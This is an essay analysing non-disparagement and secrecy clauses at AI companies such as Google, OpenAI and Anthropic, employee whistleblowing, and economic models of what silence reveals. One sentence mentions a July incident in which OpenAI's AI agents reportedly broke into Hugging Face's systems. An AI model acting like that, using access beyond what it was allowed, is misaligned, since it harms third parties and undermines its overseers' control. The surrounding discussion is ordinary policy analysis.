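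Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, joined Google in May 2023 and worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently. While on maternity leave, she came to believe that Google was complicit in Israel's conduct of the war in Gaza through Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli state. Google has said the work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks. After returning in August 2025, she wrote to her team about the contract and asked to discuss it at a meeting, but a senior manager refused. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US military use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". She and more than 600 colleagues had petitioned the chief executive against the deal. This account comes from *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), which draws on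 an interview with her.

Liguori formally resigned on 20 October, published an open letter and spoke to the BBC, saying that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. She had long accepted that Google might dismiss her for her activism, but she told Breese that "being sued by Google is different". In Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026) she urged other employees to speak out too, arguing that they were freer to do so than they thought.

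She turned out to be right about Google's later stance, but she could not have known that when she resigned. She also could not safely have relied on whistleblower law, because much of her criticism was a moral judgement about contracts that the press had already described. She might have argued that she was disclosing information about crimes, since she accuses Google of helping to commit them, and another case may show whether that argument could work. A former DeepMind engineer has brought a UK tribunal claim after emailing colleagues and handing out flyers about Google's work for Israel. According to *UK AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal*, published by the human rights information centre BHRRC, he says that this was whistleblowing and that Google wrongly treated him as having resigned. Google DeepMind disputes his account. *Google facing court for retaliation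 against Gaza whistleblower* (2026), a statement by the campaign group Foxglove, adds that he had helped to organise a petition to restore Google's ban on using AI for weapons and surveillance, which Google dropped in 2025.

Liguori's interview prompted her former colleagues to reread their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) recounts that dozens joined a discussion on an internal platform and several posted emoji alluding to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Washington Post reported the dispute on 3 November after examining one contract and interviewing two current employees. The contract set no end date for the promise. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) notes that the number of people who have signed one like it is not public.

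In response, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. A spokesperson said that Google had recently removed the post-employment restriction from contracts for new hires. Google also said it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Google left existing contracts unchanged. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) reported that staff wanted the clause removed from those too, because an executive's assurance still left them unsure what they could safely say.

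The assurance has some legal force. Under the doctrine of *promissory estoppel*, an English court can stop a company from enforcing a right if the company clearly promised not to and someone relied on that promise. A former employee who criticised Google the week after the announcement would have a decent defence. But a court would first have to decide that the executive's words were clear enough, and the company can often withdraw such a promise by giving reasonable notice. So someone thinking of writing a book about DeepMind in 2031 would much rather have a contract without the clause.

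The assurance also did not protect people who still work at Google. The change for new hires removed only the ban on criticism after employment ends, and an employer can discipline current staff for publicly attacking it whether or not their contracts mention disparagement. This may be why both of the Post's interviewees stayed anonymous, so their anonymity is weak evidence about the clause. One of them told the Post that if the clause could not be enforced, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". Another possible explanation is that Google's lawyers copied a standard paragraph from contract to contract for years without anyone thinking about it.

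Some employees seem not to have thought about it either, since they learned what they had signed only after Liguori spoke. The clause can hardly have silenced anyone who did not know about it. It may have deterred many of those who did know, or almost none, and one engineer's defiance is too little evidence to tell which. Hers was not the only resignation. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that two DeepMind researchers left in October over the company's military work.

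### Dismissal and other deterrents

If Google deleted the clause from every contract, its staff would still have reasons to keep quiet. An employee who loses her job also loses her unvested equity. She still owes her former employer confidentiality. If a criticism depends on internal facts, she may not be able to support it without breaking that promise. In a small industry, she also has to think about who will hire her next.

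OpenAI dropped its standard non-disparagement clause in 2024, but disputes over what its safety staff could tell outsiders continued. On 1 October 2026 it confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*). The Wall Street Journal wrote that they had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said an internal investigation had found a pattern of misconduct, and that its safety teams see internal findings that demand a high degree of trust. It did not say what information was involved.

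The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, deny wrongdoing. In a joint statement, they said they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs". They told NPR that OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety, which the company disputes (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, includes their individual accounts. Korbak had been a point of contact for an independent evaluator investigating a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and had reported it within minutes. Balesni said he had been working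 with OpenAI's executives and board on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning understandable to people. He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

The commentary comes from people who help AI whistleblowers and plainly side with the researchers. It stresses that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord committing companies to work with independent evaluators. This is embarrassing for OpenAI, but an internal investigation would normally have begun earlier, so the timing is weak evidence of motive. Both sides could also be sincere, since an employee can believe that talking to an evaluator was part of her job while her employer believes she went beyond what it had approved. Without the messages, or at least a description of their contents, an outsider cannot tell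 whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule or used it to get rid of people it found troublesome.

SB 53 might not have helped them even if the material concerned a grave danger, because an outside evaluator is neither the attorney general nor a federal authority and does not work for the company. A safety researcher who talks to an evaluator therefore depends on her employer's permission, and after October 2026 she has good reason to get it in writing.

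## Whether the cost of speaking removes accurate critics or careless ones

Criticising an employer can lead to a lawsuit, a lost job and lost equity, even when the criticism is right. The public would lose little if these risks mainly stopped people whose criticism was worthless. A company could even defend them as a useful filter, arguing that casual complaints drop out and the people who still speak have thought hard about what they are saying.

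### Why accurate critics fall silent

A person speaks when she values speaking more than what she expects to lose by it. That value is the most she would give up to be heard, whether she wants to warn the public or to embarrass a manager who passed her over.

OpenAI's release had no exception for true statements, so a researcher who correctly reported that the company had skipped a safety test would have risked the same equity as a colleague who made that accusation after misreading a schedule.

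An accurate critic keeps quiet whenever speaking would cost her more than it is worth to her. Suppose she would give up $100,000 to publish her warning but expects to lose $875,000 by refusing to sign the exit papers. She signs, and the public never reads the warning, however good her evidence was. Accurate critics would all speak only if each of them valued speaking at more than it cost, which might be true at $500 but is very hard to believe when the cost is most of what a person owns.

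The cost of speaking does not necessarily make the remaining criticism less reliable. If true and false criticism cost the same, and accurate and mistaken critics valued speaking equally, the cost would deter the same share of each group.

In practice, accurate and careless critics face somewhat different risks. Truth is a defence to a defamation claim, so a critic who gets the facts wrong runs an extra legal risk. But some risks are greater for accurate critics. To prove her point, an accurate critic may need to publish internal documents, which also breaks her promise of confidentiality. She may also reduce the value of her own equity. If she holds $4 million in units and publishes convincing evidence that cuts the company's value by 5%, she loses $200,000, while a colleague with the same holding who posts careless claims that nobody believes loses nothing this way.

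### Thirty critics

Suppose 30 former employees of an AI company would all criticise it in public if doing so cost them nothing. Fifteen are accurate and 15 are mistaken, so a criticism picked at random has a 50% chance of being true. The company then makes public criticism expensive for them.

| Effect of the price | Accurate critics who speak | Mistaken critics who speak | Share of criticism that is true | Accurate reports lost |
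|---|---|---|---|---|
| No price | 15 | 15 | 50% | 0 |
| Deters both groups equally | 3 | 3 | 50% | 12 |
| Deters mistaken critics more | 6 | 2 | 75% | 9 |
| Deters accurate critics more | 2 | 4 | 33% | 13 |

If a share *a* of the accurate critics and a share *m* of the mistaken ones still speak, the share of criticism that is true is:

*a* / (*a* + *m*)

This is above 50% whenever *a* is larger than *m*. The number of accurate reports lost is 15 × (1 − *a*), which does not depend on *m*. A price on speaking can therefore improve the average quality of criticism while hiding most of the true criticism.

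The harm from silencing accurate critics depends on what they know. If all 15 saw the same skipped safety test, the two who still speak can tell the public about it, and the other 13 could only have corroborated it. If each knows about a different problem, the public never learns about 13 of the 15 problems.

The effect also depends on how many criticisms someone can check. Suppose that without a cost to speaking there are 30 criticisms, half of them true, and that each true one concerns a different problem. A regulator with the staff to investigate eight, chosen at random, finds four real problems on average. If the cost leaves only six accurate critics and two mistaken ones, the same regulator investigates all eight criticisms and finds six problems. But a regulator able to investigate all 30 would find 15 problems without the cost and still only six with it. Above 12 investigations, a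 regulator finds more problems on average without the cost. So when the cost removes careless critics at a higher rate than accurate ones, it helps people who have little time for checking, including most readers of news about AI, and hurts those able to investigate many criticisms.

### What a high price filters out

The best support for the filter comes from complaints of sexual harassment. Dahl and Knepper (2022), in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported*, studied complaints to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces laws against discrimination at work. In a simplified form of their model, a worker complains if:

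*p* × *G* > *θ* × *L*

Here *p* is the chance that her complaint succeeds, *G* is what success is worth to her, *θ* is the chance that her employer fires her in retaliation, and *L* is what losing the job would cost her. Suppose success is worth $40,000, the chance of dismissal is 50% and losing the job costs $20,000. She complains if her chance of success is above 25%. If the cost of losing the job rises to $27,000, she needs a chance of almost 34%. Workers with weaker cases then don't complain, so the average complaint is stronger.

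In July 2013 North Carolina cut the most a worker could draw in state unemployment benefits from about $14,000 to $7,000, which made being fired more costly. The share of harassment complaints that the EEOC judged to have merit, previously 21%, rose by 7 percentage points relative to other Southern states.

Dahl and Knepper read the rise in quality as a sign that victims had begun to put up with more before they complained. A complaint without merit, in the EEOC's sense, may still describe real harassment that fell short of the legal standard. Workers filed 778 complaints, and Dahl and Knepper estimate that another 307 went unfiled. Their estimate is cautious because it assumes that none of the unfiled complaints had merit. If one in ten did, the same rise in quality would imply about 705 unfiled complaints, about 70 of them with merit. Researchers cannot tell from the filed complaints which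 estimate is closer.

The number of complaints in North Carolina also hardly changed relative to the other states, although it should have fallen if the only effect was to filter out some complaints. This is consistent with the model, in which employers may behave worse once complaining becomes riskier, so that new cases replace the ones that dropped out. If so, some of the rise in the quality of complaints came from worse harassment.

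The mechanism applies poorly to AI companies. A worker with a strong harassment case is more likely to be compensated than one with a weak case, so the strength of her case directly affects whether complaining is worth the cost. A former AI researcher receives no compensation for being right about a safety policy, so her decision is more likely to depend on how important she thinks her warning is and how sure she is of it. A high cost will therefore tend to filter out people with doubts. Some of them are careless, but others have doubts because they understand how complicated the question is.

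Safety complaints give more direct evidence that the cost of speaking keeps accurate critics quiet. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which reduce the financial loss from being fired. After the increases, employees filed more complaints with the workplace safety regulator, and the regulator found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the additional complaints were valid. The effects came mainly from companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations and weak internal controls. Critics' claims about AI companies usually can't be checked this way, because an inspector who can see whether a machine has a guard can't settle whether a company took too much risk by releasing a model.

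*Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017) describes a laboratory experiment that compared rules for protecting people who report wrongdoing. Protection based on what the person reporting believed was easy to get, and it led to more truthful reports and more fraudulent ones. The fraudulent reports gave prosecutors less reason to investigate, which made wrongdoing safer. So false criticism does cause harm, as people who defend penalties for speaking would expect. But the problem shrank when the rules required facts before granting protection. A company that threatens critics whether or not their claims are true has no such requirement.

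A much lower price than OpenAI's would also deter careless critics. Someone about to post an accusation on a whim will usually drop it if it might cost her $10,000. Raising the price to $875,000 mostly affects people who were willing to pay $10,000. Suppose ten of the 15 mistaken critics are careless, and the other five are so convinced or so angry that they would give up $1 million. Of the 15 accurate critics, 12 would pay at most somewhere between $20,000 and $800,000, and three would pay over $1 million. At a price of $10,000, all 15 accurate critics and five mistaken ones speak, and 75% of the criticism is true. At $875,000, three accurate critics and the same five mistaken ones speak, and the true share falls to 38%.

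Real critics may not divide up like this. But the threat of losing equity deters people who care little about speaking, and a person with a grudge may care a great deal.

### Laws that narrowed secrecy agreements

Sockin, Sojourner and Starr's (2022) study of Glassdoor reviews, *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, comes closest to a direct test of contracts like OpenAI's. It examines three state laws that limited secrecy about unlawful conduct at work. The laws took effect in 2019 and 2020, and New Jersey's covered only discrimination, harassment and retaliation. The study makes three comparisons at once: between reviews from before and after the laws, between these states and others, and between industries where secrecy agreements were more and less common. In 2017, about 70% of workers in finance and professional services were bound by such an agreement, compared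 with 41% in construction. The comparison between industries matters because the three states passed other workplace laws at about the same time, and those should have affected construction as well as finance.

The main analysis covered about 3.65 million reviews posted between 2015 and 2021. In an industry with average use of the agreements, ratings fell by about 0.16 stars out of five, or 4.7%. Reviewers wrote about 8% more in the section for drawbacks but no more in the section for good points, and mentions of harassment rose by 22%. In the final version of the study, published in 2026, ratings fell by about 6% and mentions of harassment rose by 24%, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026).

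Among people who had posted more than one review, the same person's ratings fell by 11%. Some workers had apparently been posting reviews but softening them. A former AI employee worried about a non-disparagement clause might likewise publish a criticism but leave out its most serious points.

Nobody checked whether the harsher reviews were accurate, but several other results are easier to explain if many of them were. Reviewers who gave poor ratings became 23% less likely to hide their job titles, and people who invent complaints have little reason to make themselves easier to identify. Sexual harassment complaints to the EEOC rose by 26%, although the increase among women was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The gaps between employers' ratings also widened, whereas careless complaints would probably have lowered all employers' ratings together. In the final version of the paper,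 ratings fell mainly among employers whose ratings were already low. That pattern may be fragile, because the 2022 version reported more negative reviews of employers with above-average ratings.

Investors' reactions offer a separate check on accuracy, because investors lose money when they trade on false stories. In *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025) examined the business press after states weakened secrecy agreements about misconduct. News about the affected companies became more frequent and more negative. It also moved share prices more, so investors evidently found the new information worth acting on. But investors can be wrong, and journalists had presumably thrown out the weakest tips before publication.

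The reviews might also have got worse because workplaces did, since Sockin and colleagues could not observe when any misconduct took place. An early draft by deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, makes that less likely. They found that after states limited the agreements, employers filled vacancies more quickly and workplace safety and other conditions improved, which suggests that employers had real problems to fix.

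Only three states changed their laws, so the evidence is weaker than a sample of millions would suggest. Sockin and colleagues assigned the laws to three randomly chosen states 500 times, and in 5% of these simulations ratings fell by more than they did after the real reforms. They attribute between 20% and 30% of the main effects to news coverage of secrecy agreements. They also could not separate confidentiality agreements from non-disparagement agreements, which employers often combine.

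Even so, contracts suppressed criticism on a website where people post anonymously and usually don't have large sums at stake. A former OpenAI researcher writing about her own team could hardly stay anonymous and had far more to lose, so the effect there was probably larger. The evidence about accuracy applies less well to AI companies. Workers know whether a manager harassed them, but informed people disagree about whether a company tested a model well enough. More of the criticism that former employees would voice if they lost less money by speaking might therefore be mistaken.

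### Stock options and corporate fraud

A company can make criticism costly for its staff without a non-disparagement clause by paying them in something that loses value when criticism succeeds. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, studied stock options, which let employees buy shares at a fixed price and so gain value as the share price rises. Companies that falsify their accounts usually do so to raise the share price. An employee with options therefore gains while the deception lasts and loses when somebody exposes it.

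The researchers used 784 shareholder actions involving 663 companies. According to CFO magazine, these companies granted ordinary employees options worth an average of 2.49% of their shares while the misreporting went undiscovered, compared with 1.62% at similar companies. Among the companies that misreported, those that granted more options were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations.

The companies may have used options to buy silence, but fast growth could also explain the pattern. Fast-growing companies tend to grant more options and face more pressure to exaggerate their growth, and their employees may have less to complain about while everyone is getting richer. Fortune (2017) reported a smaller difference than CFO did, with 14% more options granted during periods of alleged misreporting, so much of the gap that CFO described may reflect the kinds of company involved. In a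 published discussion of the paper, Sloan called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects". The sample could also understate the effect, because it contains only companies that shareholders eventually sued and would miss any where options kept everyone quiet and nobody ever found out.

The way AI companies pay their staff creates the same incentive on a larger scale. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, calls their employees "superstakeholders" because the companies cannot do without them and they hold large claims on future profits. The price of OpenAI's equity nearly tripled between a sale in 2023 and another in February 2024. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, outside investors began pulling out of a planned purchase of employees' equity, and staff threatened to leave en masse unless he returned. Many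 of them may simply have wanted him back, but the dismissal had also put their money at risk.

Still, criticising an AI company's safety work is unlikely to reduce the value of the critic's own equity much. Proof that a company invented its profits can destroy its share price in a day, but former employees criticised OpenAI repeatedly after May 2024 and its valuation still rose about tenfold in little more than two years. A researcher weighing this calmly would expect one more critical essay to make almost no difference to her holding. She might worry more about former colleagues who see her as a threat to their equity. OpenAI's decision to drop the non-disparagement clause did not remove either concern.

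### What employees know

Employees' silence matters less if outsiders would discover the same problems anyway. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) covers all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the 216 cases, more than any other group, and the SEC exposed fewer than 7%, according to the Whistleblowers Blog's *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010).

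Employees reported fraud even though, on the whole, they seem to lose by doing so, according to the researchers' conclusion quoted in Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud* (2010). In an early draft, excerpted in the blogger hicksian's *paradox of whistle blowing* (2008), the researchers argued that people with weak incentives speak more often than people with strong ones because they have better access to information. The study cannot show how many other employees knew about a fraud and said nothing.

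In cases of fraud against the US government, an employee who brings a successful suit can receive part of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues reported in 2007 that such rewards made employees more likely to expose fraud without increasing frivolous suits. In the laboratory experiment, by contrast, protection that was easy to obtain led to false reports. The results probably differ because only people whose claims succeed receive the reward, so careless accusers have little to gain. Rewarding critics for being right would therefore filter them by accuracy better than penalising all of them for speaking.

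Private AI companies probably depend on insiders even more than the companies in this sample did. Listed companies must publish audited accounts, and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have a reason to look for problems. Private companies disclose much less and are hard to short. But investigators can usually establish fraud from documents, while much criticism of AI companies concerns how much risk is acceptable. The 17% figure also measures how often employees were the source when a fraud came to light, not how often employees who make accusations are right.

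### Who has the most to lose at an AI company

Vested equity grows with tenure, and senior employees usually receive larger grants. Access to information probably grows with tenure and seniority too. Someone who has worked through five model releases can tell whether a rushed test was unusual, while a newcomer may mistake ordinary disorder for a scandal.

Someone leaving OpenAI early in 2024 might have had $6 million in vested units after five years, or $300,000 after 15 months. Refusing to sign would have cost the longer-serving employee about $2.6 million and the newer one about $131,000, on the same assumptions that put the cost at $875,000 for someone with $2 million. If each valued speaking at $500,000, only the newer employee would have spoken. Over many departures, the public would hear mostly from people who had seen less, and reliability could fall towards the 33% in the table.

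Research in other industries supports this only weakly. After the laws on secrecy agreements, the share of Glassdoor reviews by workers with short tenure fell by about 3 percentage points, from around 60%, as one would expect if the agreements had deterred long-serving staff more. But Sockin and colleagues found the change significant only at the 10% level, a loose standard, and most of those workers probably had no equity to lose.

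Tenure is also a rough guide to knowledge. An engineer who has spent six years on data centres may know less about a safety decision than an evaluator hired last year to test the model. And people who dislike how a company is run tend to leave early, so long-serving staff may include fewer potential critics.

A veteran may also be rich enough not to care about losing equity. Suppose she had $8 million from units she had already sold, while a newcomer had $50,000 in savings. If both lost all their remaining units, the veteran would go from $14 million to $8 million and the newcomer from $350,000 to $50,000, which is twice as large a share of what they owned. The veteran could still retire, but the newcomer would need another job, perhaps at a company reluctant to hire critics.

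Which effect is stronger depends on how much equity people have been able to sell. While OpenAI's threat was in force, sales were rare and the company capped what former employees could sell, so many of its longest-serving people were rich mainly on paper. The threat probably put heavy pressure on some of the people who knew most. It would also have silenced careless critics, and these two effects change reliability in opposite directions. Most likely, the public lost a great deal of accurate criticism, while the criticism it did hear was about as reliable as it would have been without the threat. This is close to the case in which three critics of each kind still speak, although no study has measured the accuracy of AI company critics well enough to rule out the other cases.

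A researcher who took part in OpenAI's large sale of October 2025 can probably afford to criticise the company even if she loses the units she kept. Someone who joined in 2026 may have a large grant on paper but no savings. The financial pressure to keep quiet therefore now probably falls hardest on newer employees, who have seen the least of the company.

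## What an outsider can infer from silence

Suppose two engineers left OpenAI in 2023 and neither has criticised it since. One thinks the company is careful. The other thinks it is reckless, but to keep her equity she signed a non-disparagement agreement and promised not to reveal that she had signed it. An outsider can't tell from their silence which engineer holds which view.

OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements deprived the public of criticism from former employees, and their secrecy gave outsiders a false reason to think there was little to criticise. If OpenAI had announced in 2019 that everyone who left must promise not to criticise it, few people would have mistaken the silence for approval.

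### Why silence can be bad news

Economists have mostly studied silence by companies that hold information about themselves. The best-known argument, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separately in 1981, is called *unraveling*.

Suppose five AI companies have taken the same safety test and scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Everyone knows that each company has a score, and publishing it costs nothing. If nobody publishes, outsiders assume that each company scored the average, 50, so the company with 90 gains by publishing. Outsiders then lower their guess about the other four to 40, which gives the company with 70 a reason to publish. The guess about the remaining three falls to 30, so the company with 50 publishes, and then so does the company with 30. Only the company with 10 stays silent, and outsiders can infer that it has the lowest score. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest*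 (2018) calls this reasoning "compelling and intuitive", though it depends on outsiders knowing that every company has a score.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not hurt the business. One answer economists take from the paper is that outsiders may not know whether the manager has the information. Suppose each company has a 50% chance of never having taken the safety test, and a company that didn't take it can't prove that. Companies with scores of 10 and 30 can now keep quiet and pass for companies with no score. Outsiders' best guess about a silent company is about 41, which is better than either would get by publishing, so unraveling stops at 50. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes the same result in several later models, in which someone without evidence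 cannot prove that they have none.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that Dye's model is equivalent to one in which disclosure costs some people nothing and others an infinite amount, and outsiders can't see who faces which cost. That is close to the position of people who left OpenAI. Those not bound by a non-disparagement agreement could criticise the company at little cost, while those who were bound faced a cost almost nobody would accept, and the secrecy clause kept outsiders from knowing who was bound. The match isn't perfect, because the cost was not infinite. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and accepted the risk to his equity.

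Outsiders suspect bad news when a company is silent about itself, but they tend to assume good news when a former employee is silent about the company, because they expect she would have passed on anything bad. Neither inference is justified unless they know the silent party could have spoken.

People are not very good at drawing inferences from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one player could reveal information to another or withhold it. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of the withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. Outsiders watching an AI company hardly ever get such feedback, because they seldom learn what a former employee withheld.

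### From 30% to 15%, or to 28%

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI company has a serious safety problem. Suppose also that a former employee who is free to speak has a 60% chance of publicly criticising the company if the problem exists, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. These figures are invented, but the comparison holds for many other figures.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such companies, each with one leaver who is free to speak, 300 have a problem. The leaver stays silent at 120 of those 300 companies and at 665 of the other 700. So 120 of the 785 silent leavers come from a company with a problem, and a leaver's silence lowers the chance that the company has a problem from 30% to about 15%.

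Now suppose that 80% of leavers have secretly promised not to criticise and keep their promise. At the 300 companies with a problem, 240 leavers are bound and another 24 are free but stay silent, for a total of 264 silent leavers. At the other 700, 560 are bound and 133 are free but silent, for a total of 693. The chance of a problem after one silence is 264 out of 957, or about 28%. The silence is almost worthless as evidence, but an outsider who has never heard of the agreements will still take it as a good sign and put the chance of a problem at 15%.

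The mistake gets much bigger when several people leave and all of them are silent. If a share *b* of leavers is bound and *n* leavers say nothing, the chance of a problem is:

0.3 × *s*ⁿ / (0.3 × *s*ⁿ + 0.7 × *t*ⁿ)

The chance that a departing employee stays silent is *s* = *b* + 0.4 × (1 − *b*) if there is a problem and *t* = *b* + 0.95 × (1 − *b*) if there isn't.

| Share of leavers secretly bound | After one silent leaver | After five | After ten |
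|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 0.6% | Under 0.01% |
| 50% | 24% | 8% | 2% |
| 80% | 28% | 19% | 12% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

After ten employees leave silently, an outsider who believes they were all free to speak will be practically certain that nothing is wrong at the company. If 80% of them are bound by non-disparagement agreements, the outsider should instead put the probability that something is wrong at 12%.

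The formula treats each leaver as a separate piece of evidence, which overstates how much their silence shows. Some of the ten may never have been in a position to notice the problem. OpenAI also used a standard form, so if one leaver was bound, others probably were too. Suppose the outsider thinks there is an 80% chance that a company binds everybody and a 20% chance that it binds nobody. The chance of a problem is then 27% after ten silences, only slightly below the 28% after one, and an eleventh would hardly change it.

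If the company published a list of who had signed, the outsider could ignore the silence of those people and consider only the former employees who were free to speak. If she knew that two silent former employees were free to speak, the chance would fall to 7%. Secrecy about who signed therefore also hurts a company that has done nothing wrong, because the silence of its contented former employees can't improve its reputation.

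In this example, criticism from a former employee is equally strong evidence whether or not her colleagues are bound by non-disparagement agreements, because the bound ones never speak. Either way, it raises an outsider's estimate of the chance of a problem from 30% to 84%. But the agreements reduce the chance of hearing from any one leaver from 21.5% to 4.3%.

### Asking who is free to speak

Even if people bound by a non-disparagement agreement can't reveal it, perhaps those who aren't bound can say so. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong on 30 May 2024, tried to organise such statements. Its model was the *warrant canary*, a statement on a communications company's website that the company has never received a secret government demand for customer data. If the company receives one, the law may forbid it to mention the demand, but it can remove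 the statement.

The organisers listed some former OpenAI staff in a public spreadsheet and invited anyone not bound by a non-disparagement agreement to say so in a comment or an email. As more people said they were free to speak, the rest would stand out more. This is another case of *unraveling*, in which people disclose their freedom to speak rather than a test score.

At first, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* counted more than 500 people who might have signed non-disparagement agreements and only three who had publicly reported being released from them. At least 12 people on the list worked on AI policy and six on safety evaluations, and the post named nine who held senior positions. A later edit raised the number of reported releases to five and identified four people who had never been bound by an agreement, including Kokotajlo and Gretchen Krueger.

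Naming people got far more answers than the general appeal did. Four of the nine responded. Three said they hadn't signed: Chris Painter of METR, which evaluates AI models; Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Safety Institute; and Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Beth Barnes, METR's head of research, had signed, but OpenAI had recently released her. So the list of people who "may have signed" included some who never did. It would be a mistake to assume that three-quarters of the other five never signed either, because people who never signed can most easily say so.

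The organisers thought OpenAI had probably not written to everyone, because so few people had confirmed a release. Kelsey Piper, the journalist who broke the story, disagreed in the comments. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the release all told her afterwards that OpenAI had released them. Apart from people with mutual clauses, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received an email. Those who had signed earlier didn't reliably get one, but OpenAI released them if they asked.

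Piper's contacts were willing to talk to a reporter, so they may not have been typical, but her evidence is still better than a lack of comments on a forum. Suppose OpenAI had released 90% of the people who signed, and 2% of those released had announced it. Someone who stayed silent would then have about a 10% chance of still being bound, the same chance an outsider should have estimated before the appeal began. A canary is therefore informative about people who don't take part only if most of those who are free to take part do so.

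Jacob Hilton, who had been released, gave several reasons why other released employees stayed quiet. Some worried about the remaining legal uncertainty or about retaliation, and some were taking their time. Most didn't want to attach their names to a controversy, and most had no wish to criticise their old employer. Another former employee, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, was still bound to keep the agreement secret after the company lifted the promise not to disparage, so announcing the release would have broken the agreement. The personnel department gave permission to announce it when asked, but someone less persistent might have stayed quiet.

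Outsiders could not easily tell who was free to criticise OpenAI. The company told Barnes by email that it would release her from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms but not from the whole agreement, which the two sides could change only in a document they both signed. Baker (2024), in *Which of the names below will I receive significant evidence are NOT*, ran a play-money prediction market on the nine senior people. He had to decide whether Barnes still counted as bound, and concluded that she didn't because she seemed unworried about legal trouble for criticising the company.

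One commenter raised a deeper objection. Warrant canaries are supposed to work because the American government has much less power to make people lie than to make them keep quiet, but private contracts may not have that limit. An exit agreement could, in principle, require the signer to tell anyone who asked that she had signed nothing. The commenter thought a court might throw out such a term, and found it hard to imagine OpenAI suing someone for failing to lie. The organisers replied that nobody had to post a statement in advance for their scheme to work, as long as free people spoke up. That doesn't fully meet the objection, because outsiders could learn nothing from a declaration of freedom if bound people had to make one too. But nobody in the discussion pointed to an agreement with such a term, and a company that used one would take a large risk with its reputation.

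The organisers worried most about officials and evaluators who might have to judge OpenAI while under a promise not to criticise it. Hilton thought this worry was exaggerated, since people in those jobs already avoid attacking particular companies in order to look impartial. One commenter proposed a test in which an official would have to say something bland about OpenAI and outsiders would later have to discover that she had withheld something bad she knew because of the non-disparagement clause, not because of ordinary confidentiality. That is a fair standard for accusing someone of a breach of trust, but outsiders could almost never meet it. A more practical suggestion in another comment was that people taking independent leadership positions could state clearly that they have no conflicts of interest, including legal obligations to a company.

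### The concealed agreements at Anthropic

OpenAI was not the only AI company with agreements that signers could not mention. In mid-2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that he was confident, from private information, that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to promise not to disparage it and to keep that promise secret. He said he knew of no case of Anthropic withholding vested equity, as OpenAI had threatened to do, but thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad.

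A few people responded that they were free of such agreements, and their wording mattered. A former Anthropic employee who had left in June 2023 wrote that he was not under one. Another commenter pointed out that Kokotajlo could truthfully say the same about OpenAI, because he had refused to sign. The former employee then added that Anthropic had never offered him one. Current employees also said they were free, but this was weaker evidence because OpenAI's staff had not seen their non-disparagement clause until they left.

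Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied in July, and another founder, Jack Clark, confirmed that his reply was the company's official position. *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies* collects the exchange. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity, but that it had put standard non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. It had been removing them since 1 June. He said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised concerns about safety.

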